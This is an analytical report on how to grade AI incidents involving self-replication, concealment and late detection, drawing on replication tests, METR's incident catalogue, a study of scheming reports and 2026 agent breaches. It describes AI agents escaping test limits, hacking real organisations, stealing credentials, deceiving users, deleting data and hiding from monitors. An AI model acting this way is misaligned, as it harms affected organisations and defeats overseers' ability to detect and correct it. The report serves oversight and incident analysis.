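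Other tests define replication differently, so their success rates are not comparable. *SOCK* (2025) found success in 26 of 40 model-task pairings (65 percent), but it counts copying a local file as a simple form of replication. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) comes closer to measuring hidden scaling, because it gives an agent a high risk score only if the agent both replicates and multiplies excessively. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models in that study attempted to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster. This qualifies the UK institute's finding, since a model that never copies itself unprompted in one setting may do so readily when extra copies would help with its task.

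Air and colleagues tested whether AI models could complete the whole sequence, from breaking into a machine to running a working copy on it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4. In a separate trial, a small, openly available model given a single instruction spread from one machine to three others, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

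Several conditions made this easier than it would be outside the test. The researchers told the models to replicate and named the target, which had an easily exploited weakness and no defences. The Claude and GPT models also copied another model's weights, because they had no access to their own. The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to about 73 percent for Opus 4.6 and 15 percent for GPT-5.4. A copy also needs a machine with suitable processors, and few machines reachable from the internet have them. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test this.

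The growth model becomes unrealistic at the trial's speed of slightly under an hour per copy. If ten copies doubled every hour and each had a 0.0001 chance of exposure per day, the formula would give a median of about 115,000 copies at detection, after less than 14 hours. A system would run out of suitable machines long before that. The model also assigns each copy a daily risk of exposure, although the moment of copying may be the most visible, since it takes a purchase, a break-in or a large transfer of data. If each new copy instead carried a one in 1,000 chance of exposure when it was made, the median would be about 690 new copies at any speed. Faster growth would then leave less time to respond, but the system would be no larger when detected.

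Researchers still disagree about how to read this evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It weighs two studies from 2025, one weakly for and one weakly against, and finds that neither showed sustained replication against realistic obstacles. Air and colleagues later filled part of that gap by testing the steps together, but they did not test defended targets or long-term survival. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, from November 2026, still estimates replication ability by combining success rates on sub-tasks. Given the UK institute's caution about component tests, such an estimate seems unable to prove that a model can complete the whole process. The tests show that what models can do when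 asked is increasing fast, but they do not estimate how often a copy would expose itself, which matters just as much in the growth model.

### The rogue replication threat model since 2024

Many of these tests go back to a definition in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The paper called a system capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" if it could make money, spend it on computing power, and install and improve itself on new machines. The definition leaves out escape from the developer because somebody might leak or steal the weights. In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, built on this work with its rogue replication threat model, which treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat.

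At the time, models were far from being able to do this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that even in August 2025, GPT-5 completed software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes only half the time, while estimates suggested that replication would require tasks lasting several weeks. Air and colleagues cite METR's more recent finding that this task length doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it would grow from GPT-5's level to a 40-hour working week by around the end of 2026. Task length is only a rough guide to replication, which also depends on getting past identity checks and other people's security.

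Developers have loosened their policies on autonomous replication even though the measured ability has risen sharply. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's abilities, originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. Neither company's policy now treats this ability alone as a reason to delay a model.

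The likely setting has also changed from the older picture, in which a system copied its weights to machines outside the company. Bollinger and colleagues argue that stealing weights is becoming less central, because an agent could get much of its ability from continued access to a commercial model. Growth may also begin inside a developer. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded in May 2026 that models could start minimal rogue deployments at all four companies it studied.

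### Who outside the developer could notice

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts, including security engineers and open-source investigators, about what outsiders could see. Their answers suggest that the chance of exposure depends heavily on where a system runs.

A system that relies on a leading commercial model sends each step of its reasoning to one of a few providers. A cybersecurity director called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". Cloud companies can also see unusual bills and new machines, but they struggle because so much legitimate software behaves the same way. A security engineer said of years of attempts to flag unusual behavior automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". Some providers also let business customers turn off the logging of a model's inputs and outputs.

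If an agent is part of a vendor's software, the vendor may be the only one able to see a pattern across its clients. Each client sees only its own share of the activity, and the vendor has no duty to disclose the rest.

Members of the public also notice some incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users had shared and found 698 credible incidents of deception or similar behavior between October 2025 and March 2026. Bollinger and colleagues caution that these are not evidence of systems operating on their own. An agent that runs entirely on someone's own hardware leaves almost no external trace, so the only outside record may be a complaint from a person who dealt with it.

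They conclude that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control "in real time or with high confidence". They rate replication across infrastructure as hard for outsiders to detect in practice, but much more feasible to detect if regulators can get companies' data. Public evidence may therefore show that something happened, but seldom early enough to stop the system from growing. People at the developer and its suppliers are best placed to detect it in time.

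A capable system would have trouble avoiding that view. One interviewee said running a leading model takes at least eight to 16 specialized processors, so 490 separately hosted copies would need about 3,900 to 7,800. Another said models on inexpensive home computers are "really not that smart". But this limit is weakening. In Air and colleagues' tests, a small open model running on a single data-centre processor replicated as often as GPT-5.4, and it could also run on high-end consumer hardware.

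### Staying small and spreading widely

A system could limit its number of copies to avoid notice, but it would then have little computing power, and responders who found it would have few copies to remove. *The Closing Window* accepts that some replicating systems might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm. Hidden operation by such systems could last for months without being severe.

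A small operation is less reassuring when a single copy has valuable access. A copy on a developer's own cluster might alter safety software or pass credentials to a later model without help from other copies. A small system can also stay hidden for a year before it starts to grow, and lose little by waiting. Anyone who graded the operation by its size just before that growth would have underrated it.

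According to *The Closing Window*, a catastrophically dangerous system that has already spread widely could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a population of agents that keeps running after its task ends and that no single party has the authority to stop. A company deploying agents can limit their number, resources and total spending, but it has to set those limits in advance. Once such a population exists, governments and cloud companies might keep it small by denying it computing power, even if they could not find every copy.

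Once a system has reached that point, discovering it no longer gives people much control over it, so its severity is high whether or not anyone knows about it. Its copies, money and access are a better basis for grading it than how long it went unnoticed. But investigators can count only the copies they find, so a grade based on that count is a minimum.

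## Hidden because nobody looked, or hidden because the system concealed itself

When investigators find a copy of a model that has been running for a month, they will want to know why nobody found it sooner. Oversight may have been weak, with nobody looking or somebody missing something obvious. The system may also have concealed itself by taking steps to avoid notice. Weak oversight is a failure by the people in charge, whereas concealment is the system's own behavior and may help predict what it will do next.

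The two cases also require different repairs. A developer that never read its logs can start reading them. If the system altered the records of its own activity, reading the logs may not help, and the developer may have to retrain the model or withdraw it.

### Telling weak oversight from concealment

An investigator can ask whether ordinary checks would have revealed the copy, and whether somebody would have noticed it if the system had not hidden it. Sometimes the answer to both questions is no. Suppose an agent erases its entries from a log that nobody has opened for a year. Staff would have missed the copy even without the erasure because they weren't reading the log, and reading it would not have helped because the entries were gone. Neither the staff nor the agent alone accounts for the delay. The agent still erased the entries, and investigators can learn as much about it from that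 whether or not anyone was going to read the log.

Missing traces do not prove concealment. Many programs delete temporary files when they finish, and many companies delete logs on a schedule. An agent that leaves something out of its report may have hidden it or just written a short report. To tell which, investigators need to know how the agent came to delete or omit the information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that incident databases usually lack this evidence, because companies contribute voluntarily and leave out sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task.

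In 2026 there was evidence of both gaps in monitoring and concealment by AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute had no purpose-built monitoring to watch one of its tests live, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, so agents could have gone unnoticed during that test without concealing themselves. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the news, lists evading monitoring among the behaviors reported that September. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. If that is right, oversight can become too weak even if nobody neglects it.

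### What each reason predicts

Concealment makes a clean audit less reassuring. Suppose a developer has found one unsanctioned copy, thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a second, and runs an audit that finds nothing. If the audit catches 90 percent of copies that do not hide, the chance of a second copy falls to about 1 percent. If the copies hide and the audit catches 20 percent of them, the chance falls only to about 8 percent. These numbers are invented, but any audit that concealment can defeat will have the same problem.

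A company that missed one copy because it lacked monitoring has probably missed other things, as OpenAI found when it reviewed its old model runs. But once the company has adequate monitoring, it can search for the rest with some confidence. If the system instead succeeded in concealing itself, the company first has to find out whether it can trust its monitoring.

Much of this concerns how likely later incidents are, which is separate from how severe the current one is. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case in which the two differ. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran the scripts or sent an email. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the behavior was a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, in which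 outsiders plant instructions to hijack a model. Nobody lost anything, so a grade based on consequences would be close to zero, but the scripts were still a good reason to examine other agents with the same training.

Weak oversight does not seem to justify a higher grade for the incident, because any extra harm from late detection is already counted in the outcome. It does justify criticism of the overseer. Concealment is a better reason for a higher provisional grade, because it makes estimates of the incident's extent less reliable. In threat models whose endpoint is losing the ability to prevent harm, a system that can defeat its overseers' checks has also moved closer to that endpoint. If the endpoint is damage, concealment fits better in a separate assessment of the system.

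Some analysts already count concealment by the system toward an incident's severity level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists deception and scheming among the behaviors behind its Level 2 rating of the summer's breaches.

### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR, the non-profit that developed the rogue replication threat model, scores concealment separately from other misconduct. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR compiled the catalogue for a risk report on February and March 2026 and adds incidents as it finds them. The catalogue held 44 incidents in mid-June, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

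METR scores each incident on two axes. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each axis has four tiers, based on the level of oversight needed to catch or stop the act. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active human investigation or an effort to shut it down.

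An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to achieve the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover the act reliably. Seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's published accounts of Opus 4.7, so in those cases the model is scoring its own actions. Independent checks of those scores would be useful.

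Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from transcripts or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of the incidents if somebody applied it.

Deception was thus common in the catalogue, but none of it would have evaded a company that was monitoring its agents. Routine monitoring by a developer should have caught even the five most deceptive cases, which a user relying on the agent's own account might have missed. METR also marks the incidents that came close in severity to what an agent would need to do to set up a minimal rogue deployment. It thinks that agents are still far from being able to make such a deployment withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.

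The catalogue is not a random sample. Eighteen of the 44 incidents come from METR's own tests of models' abilities, in which it found more than 100 cheating solutions and chose the most interesting after a quick review. Twenty-four come from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and three from an OpenAI blog post, and METR believes most of these happened in real use. Companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behavior. The figure of 25 in 44 therefore can't be used to estimate how often misbehaving agents are deceptive, and Anthropic's large share may only reflect how much it publishes.

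METR warns that public accounts often contain little information and that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. This caveat matters most for the finding that no agent effectively disabled monitors or erased logs, because incidents of that kind would be among the least likely to appear in the catalogue.

### Incidents that users noticed and posted

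The Centre for Long-Term Resilience drew its 698 incidents from ordinary users' posts. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as misalignment combined with covertness. A system is misaligned if its goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers, and covert if it hides its activities, objectives or abilities from human oversight. An agent that openly ignores an order is misaligned but not scheming, though the study also counts such behavior, which it calls "scheming-related".

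The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from X, dated between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI along with words suggesting scheming or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a chat. A fast, cheap model narrowed these to 183,420 posts, which Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 0 to 9. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged duplicates to reach the final count.

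The score mainly rates the strength of the evidence:

- A 2 is a claim without a transcript or screenshot.
- A 5 requires clear evidence of misalignment, covertness or both, and mundane explanations must be less plausible. The evidence may still be partial or the behavior minor.
- A 7 requires strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a skeptical expert.
- An 8 is for behavior that is more severe or more clearly strategic, or that shows both misalignment and covertness.
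- A 9 requires unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behavior.

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Agreement was 0.70 between the experts and 0.77 between the model and their consensus, on a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6 and 29 scored 7. A score of 5 does not require both misalignment and covertness, so the total is not a count of scheming as the study defines it. The only incident to score 8 was public. An agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular programming library, after he rejected the agent's code.

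A separate harm score, from 0 to 6, depends largely on how much effort the consequences required and how widely they spread, and going unnoticed does not raise it. Some of the most damaging incidents involved no apparent attempt to hide. A Claude agent ran one command that deleted a live system with two and a half years of student submissions, and a Google coding tool that a user had told to clear a cache deleted the contents of an entire drive. Two deceptions lasted far longer and apparently did less damage. An agent running the Kimi model posed as Claude Opus for seven hours, and Grok spent months describing review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that the more severe harms are hard to attribute to strategic scheming and may be better explained by misread instructions.

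The idea of covertness in *Scheming in the wild* is also broader than METR's idea of deception. The paper lists self-replication under covertness because unexpected copies could help a system evade oversight. In one reported case, Gemini was in a planning-only mode when it started a second agent with permission to change files. That was unsanctioned, but starting another agent is not in itself a step to avoid notice.

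*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts conduct toward severity without requiring concealment. It treats a coding session as severe if the misbehavior was flagrant or had significant consequences. "Flagrant" covers evidence of malicious intent and also blatant and persistent misbehavior, which should be easier to notice.

### What a sample of noticed incidents cannot show

The monthly count of incidents rose from 65 to 319, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints does not explain the rise. The rise could reflect wider use of agents, more posting of good evidence, or a greater tendency to misbehave. Researchers would need to know how many interactions passed without incident to separate these explanations.

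Eastern Eye (2026) later reported that the centre's observatory had recorded more than 1,600 loss-of-control incidents that year, most of them posted by software developers. An incident can enter the database only if somebody notices it, recognizes that it matters and posts about it. Confidentiality prevents many professionals from sharing what they see, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data.

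Such a sample is least informative about concealment. Suppose agents cause 10,000 open incidents and 10,000 concealed ones, and users notice and post one in 100 of the open incidents but only one in 1,000 of the concealed ones. The database will hold 100 open incidents and 10 concealed ones, so concealment will appear in 9 percent of the records although it occurred in half of the incidents. If systems then get better at hiding, and users post only one in 10,000 concealed incidents, the total falls from 110 to 101 and the problem appears to shrink.

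The study may contain an example of this. It found no clear cases in which a model's stated reasoning differed from its actual reasoning, possibly because people rarely notice such differences outside experiments. Neither this study nor METR's catalogue contains operations that stayed hidden, so they cannot show whether hidden operations are worse than the ones people find.

### The argument from luck

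If a severity grade depends on whether anyone noticed the operation, it can also depend on chance. Suppose a guard checks a cluster on one night in ten, chosen at random. Two copies of a model run on different nights, do the same work and stop at dawn. The guard happens to check on the first copy's night, sees it and leaves it running. If undetected operation counts as more severe, the second copy gets the higher grade, even though both copies had the same effects. Had the guard checked on the other night instead, the grades would have been reversed.

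Defenders of the higher level can reply that severity already depends on luck. When an agent deletes a database, the result is a disaster without a backup and an inconvenience with one, and few people object to grading these differently. Philosophers call this general problem moral luck. But having a backup changes how much somebody loses, whereas nobody loses more because of the second copy than because of the first. If the guard had stopped the first copy at midnight, its outcome would have been different, and a grade based on consequences would already reflect that. The argument from luck therefore counts against a separate level for undetected operation but not against grades based on outcomes.

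It also has less force in advance. When a planner compares a cluster that guards check every night with one that they check every tenth night, the chance that somebody looks is a real difference between the two policies.

### Grading by detectability

Grading severity by detectability, meaning how much oversight is needed to notice an operation, keeps the grade from depending on whether anyone happened to look. If one look at the list of running processes would reveal either of two unsanctioned copies of an AI, both get the same grade, even if only one was found. A third copy, disguised so well that only a full audit could reveal it, would get a higher grade.

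METR's tiers can separate a clumsy shortcut from a deception that would survive a closer look. A scale that recorded only whether an incident was detected would put all 44 incidents in the catalogue in one class, because somebody noticed every one of them. Under METR's approach, effective concealment raises a copy's grade, but a failure to look at an obvious copy does not.

Detectability alone would be a poor measure of severity, since an act can be hard to notice simply because it is small. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's earlier tests had missed and that appeared when staff began using a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new monitoring that follows a model's whole course of action, and then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably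 more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model connected to other machines in its user's area and tried but failed to reach some that belonged to other employees.

A scale based only on detectability would rank the actions that monitoring missed above the ones it caught. With METR's second axis, a trivial act that an agent hides well can score high for deception and low for overreach.

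### Judging what would have happened

Grading severity by detectability requires judging what would have happened under oversight that may never have existed. Replays like OpenAI's can partly test this judgment, but a model may act differently the second time, and outsiders usually lack the access to run a replay.

Graders also have to decide what counts as routine oversight. The activity that OpenAI's on-call staff let continue in June was easy to detect if routine oversight includes staff who recognize what they are looking at, but harder to detect if it means the staff and instructions the company actually had. As automatic monitors become common, routine checks will also catch acts that once required a special investigation, so identical incidents several years apart could get different grades unless graders tie the standard to a date.

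The grade can still depend on luck in where the system was running, because the same act is easier to notice on a machine that keeps full logs than on one that keeps none. A grader could ask what a typical well-run company would have seen, but would then be grading an imagined version of the incident. Hindsight is also a problem, because an operation that investigators have already found tends to look easier to find than it was.

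The judgment is hardest when records are missing, because investigators may be unable to tell whether an agent erased them or the company never kept them. The incident would deserve a much higher grade if the agent erased them.

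## How long the AI incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

By the end of November 2026, developers, the organizations their agents had entered, and outside researchers had published enough dates to compare how long incidents went unnoticed with how much damage they did. The table lists the main cases. All dates are in 2026, and "unknown" marks a detail without reliable confirmation.

| Case | Start | First notice | Containment | Public disclosure | Known damage |
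|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models at three organizations | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July | 30 July | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred database rows, harmful code on 15 outside systems |
| Gemini at three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | Access to the companies' systems, otherwise unknown |
| OpenAI agent at Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | OpenAI by 12 August, the Australian agency on 11 September | End of the agent's run unknown, portal offline on 15 September | 24 September | Access to internal files and settings, no sign of access to patient records |
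| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | On the internet from 8 July, inside Hugging Face from 11 July | Hugging Face by about 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face cut access on 13 July, OpenAI began containment on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Stolen credentials, internal data and private code, administrator-level access |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | Late July | A software maintainer caught the most serious attempt, date unknown | Unknown | 4 August | None known |
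| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Unknown | The wiki's maintainer, date unknown | Unknown | 4 September | About 17,000 posts, weeks of cleaning up |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agents at Epoch AI, reportedly Gemini | 20 October | Epoch AI, exact time unknown | Unknown | By 16 November | Unknown |
| OpenAI agent's email scripts | Some weeks before 18 November | Unknown | The agent never ran the scripts | 18 November | None |

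### From authorized work to unsanctioned operation

Most of these operations began as authorized work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking OpenAI's hacking tests, and their operation became unsanctioned when they exceeded the tests' limits. Anthropic's and Google's agents were also taking security tests. The agent in the Medicare case was researching public medical spending and began by using a public website in the ordinary way. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it certain information.

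It is harder to say when Anthropic's agents left their scope. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told its models to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions set no limits on where to look and wrongly stated that there was no internet access. The models were following their instructions when they searched beyond the fictional network, but nobody had authorized them to enter real companies' systems. In the British tests, the agents were allowed to use the internet, so they left their scope through what they did there.

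In all these cases, somebody knew the agents were running but did not know, at least at first, what they were doing. None is a confirmed case of a copy running for weeks without its developer's knowledge. The incidents are therefore better evidence about unnoticed misconduct by authorized agents than about hidden copies, which could be harder to find because there may be no test record to review.

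### Hugging Face noticed within days

The Hugging Face breach was the most damaging of the well-documented cases, and the company noticed it quickly. Dubach, using Hugging Face's forensic timeline, dates the first recovered action to 9 July, the entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July and the end of the agents' access to 13 July. The daily totals add up to 17,613 actions. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI tools.

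The agents did extensive damage in the two days before Hugging Face noticed them. OpenAI found that they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. If Hugging Face had noticed after one day, it might have protected some of the code and credentials, but the agents could already have had administrator access.

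OpenAI had better opportunities before the breach. The on-call staff who let the hacking test continue in June had worked out that agents were using the shared software store as a message board. On 10 July, an agent posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the message board that replaced it. Somebody reading the board that day could have warned Hugging Face to cancel the credentials before the agents got in, although the agents might have found others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

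The earlier delay may also have affected the agents themselves. According to OpenAI, the model behind the July message board had been in training while the first board and the unauthorized internet access were available. If it learned during training that these methods worked, leaving them open in May and June made the July breach more likely. OpenAI reports only this overlap, which does not prove that the earlier access led to the July breach.

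OpenAI's delay also harmed OpenAI itself after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access. Agents also took control of a cloud cluster and may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI then had to rebuild the cluster. If it had traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents on 13 July, it would have had six days to remove the material.

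On 20 July, Hugging Face reported that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. It is unclear when its investigators found the name. If they already had it on 17 July, when OpenAI asked about its own data, sharing it then could have helped the two companies make the connection before the agents regained access on 19 July.

### Breaches that developers found by searching old records

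Going by the recorded dates, the Medicare breach went unnoticed for much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The agent got into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, at most 54 days later, after a review of billions of agent runs.

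According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September and attributed the delay to checking the facts. It emailed an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, saw the email the next afternoon. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach.

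The delay may not have added to what the agent did. It had read parts of internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent kept any access or reached patient records. But the weakness remained, and someone else could have used it for 12 weeks. If OpenAI had written to the agency on 12 August and the agency had taken the same five days to respond, the portal would have closed around 17 August, four weeks earlier. No public evidence shows that another intruder got in during those weeks, so the known effect of the delay is the extra exposure.

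The government treated the damage and the delay as separate matters. Services Australia marked the incident as low impact, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless complained about OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government had missed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect it.

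Anthropic's cases went unnoticed for longer still. The earliest dated from April, about three months before the company found it. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The review started on 23 July and found suspicious records that day. By the next day, Anthropic had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs. When it contacted the affected organizations on 27 July, it could reach only two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

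In the most serious incident, a Claude model gained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model uploaded a harmful software package to a public registry, and the package ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, long before Anthropic knew of the incident. This stopped the package from spreading, but the security company still needed to know that its credentials had been stolen.

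Earlier notice would have let the affected organizations change credentials and fix the weaknesses the models had used. It could also have prevented some of the later runs, because the mistaken internet connection remained in place until July. Anthropic has not published the date of each run, so it is impossible to say how many. The company acknowledges that live monitoring of the logs, or a more thorough review of them, could have revealed the problem sooner, so the three-month delay reflects when somebody looked more than how well the models had hidden.

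Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to a failure of test operations than to a failure of the models. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that the company revised this explanation after disclosure, on 31 August, when the number of incidents had reached four. Anthropic still described an operational failure, but added two problems in the models' behavior: they reasoned their way to a convenient conclusion, and they were willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A severity grade assigned in late July would not have accounted for either problem.

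The three July incidents all involved tests by Irregular, an Israeli security company. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed wrongly configured isolation and said the company had fixed the problem "during the same day where everything happened". For Anthropic's earliest cases, "the same day" can only mean the day somebody discovered the problem, after three months of exposure.

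Much less is known about Google's case. BZH Life, a Ukrainian news site, places it in May and says that Gemini gained access to the systems of three real companies during a security test. The incident became public in September, but it is unclear who noticed it first or when. If Google knew in May, it disclosed the incident late but may have responded quickly. If Google found out only in September, nobody at the company could have responded for about four months. It is also unclear when Meta's case was first noticed. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) includes it among five cases that three companies disclosed but doesn't give that date.

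### Outsiders who noticed first

In the German wiki case, the first person to notice could do little to stop the agents. The wiki, a site for software developers called DSEwiki, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 agent posts there and reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

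By then, the wiki's maintainer had been dealing with the agents for weeks. According to an informal account from eChai Ventures, a start-up network, the agents created about 400 pages a day for five days while he deleted about 100 a day. He then spent his evenings over the next five weeks deleting the rest. At those rates, about 1,500 pages remained after the five days, and about 300 would have remained if OpenAI had stopped the agents after the first day.

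It is unclear whether OpenAI could have done so. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the episode. If staff found out while the agents were still posting, they missed a chance to limit the damage; otherwise, they could only have explained to the maintainer what had happened and helped him clean up.

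In October, another target noticed agents on its site, but the incident continued. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account, describes an experiment by the company Trajectory Labs. The company gave agents an impossible task, to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organization behind the mathematics test.

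Epoch AI noticed the agents and set up a channel for them to write to its staff. In three hours it received 487 messages and more than 36,000 requests to a test address it had prepared. When the experimenters moved the agents to a copy of the website, some recognized the copy and went back to the real one. Epoch AI seems to have detected the agents quickly, but the first attempt to contain them failed. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently.

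### The tests that British researchers were studying

The UK AI Security Institute ran its tests to observe what agents did, so its researchers expected to examine the results. In late July it ran 122 tests with live internet access, and agents took unauthorized actions online in 10 of them, according to Cross. The Institute for Security and Technology counts 17 such actions, 15 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute published its findings on 4 August, days after the tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI disclosed two further cases the same day.

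A plan to examine the results meant the public heard about the actions sooner, but it did not stop the most serious one. In that case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer saw through the attempt and refused. The institute had no live monitoring, so the project had to rely on its own checks. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the researchers might have found out only after other people had installed it.

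The British tests also make it harder to classify operations as either detected or undetected. The researchers knew which agents were running, planned to study them and kept records, but they could still have missed a harmful act as it happened. Such observation makes late discovery less likely but does not guarantee that anyone will intervene in time.

### Does a longer delay mean more damage?

Three cases have enough dates for a rough comparison. The delays below run from the agents' entry into the target's systems.

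| Case | Until the target noticed | Until the developer noticed | Relative damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 2 days | 9 days | Greatest |
| Anthropic's earliest incidents | Unnoticed until Anthropic contacted them | About 3 months | Intermediate |
| Medicare portal | 84 days | At most 54 days | Least |

The Hugging Face breach was noticed soonest but did the most damage, while the other two went unnoticed for weeks or months and did less. Ranking the damage takes judgment, but putting Hugging Face first is fairly safe. The agents in that breach obtained administrator access across several clusters and took private code. The Medicare agent reached aggregate statistics and internal files on a portal that held no personal records. A scale that ranked these incidents by how long they went unnoticed would put the Hugging Face breach last.

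Delay can increase the harm an operation does, even if people notice the most damaging operations fastest. That may happen because large breaches tend to attract attention. Suppose one operation does 100 units of harm a day and somebody notices it after two days, while another does one unit a day and goes unnoticed for 54 days. The first does 200 units of harm in total and the second does 54, but noticing either one earlier would have reduced its harm.

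The ranking also depends on when the delay is taken to start and whose knowledge ends it. OpenAI's delay is 69 days, longer than in the Medicare case, if it runs from the agents' first notes to each other on 12 May until 20 July. It is about two weeks if it ends when one internal team noticed the message board. A severity scale that used delay would need a rule for choosing among these figures, or a company could report whichever made it look best.

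The agents' access explains the damage better than the delay in detecting them does. The Hugging Face agents had credentials that gave them access to other systems, and many of them shared what they found. Redwood Research estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were involved. A single agent on an old statistics portal could gain much less, whether it went unnoticed for a day or a month.

### What official inquiries could establish

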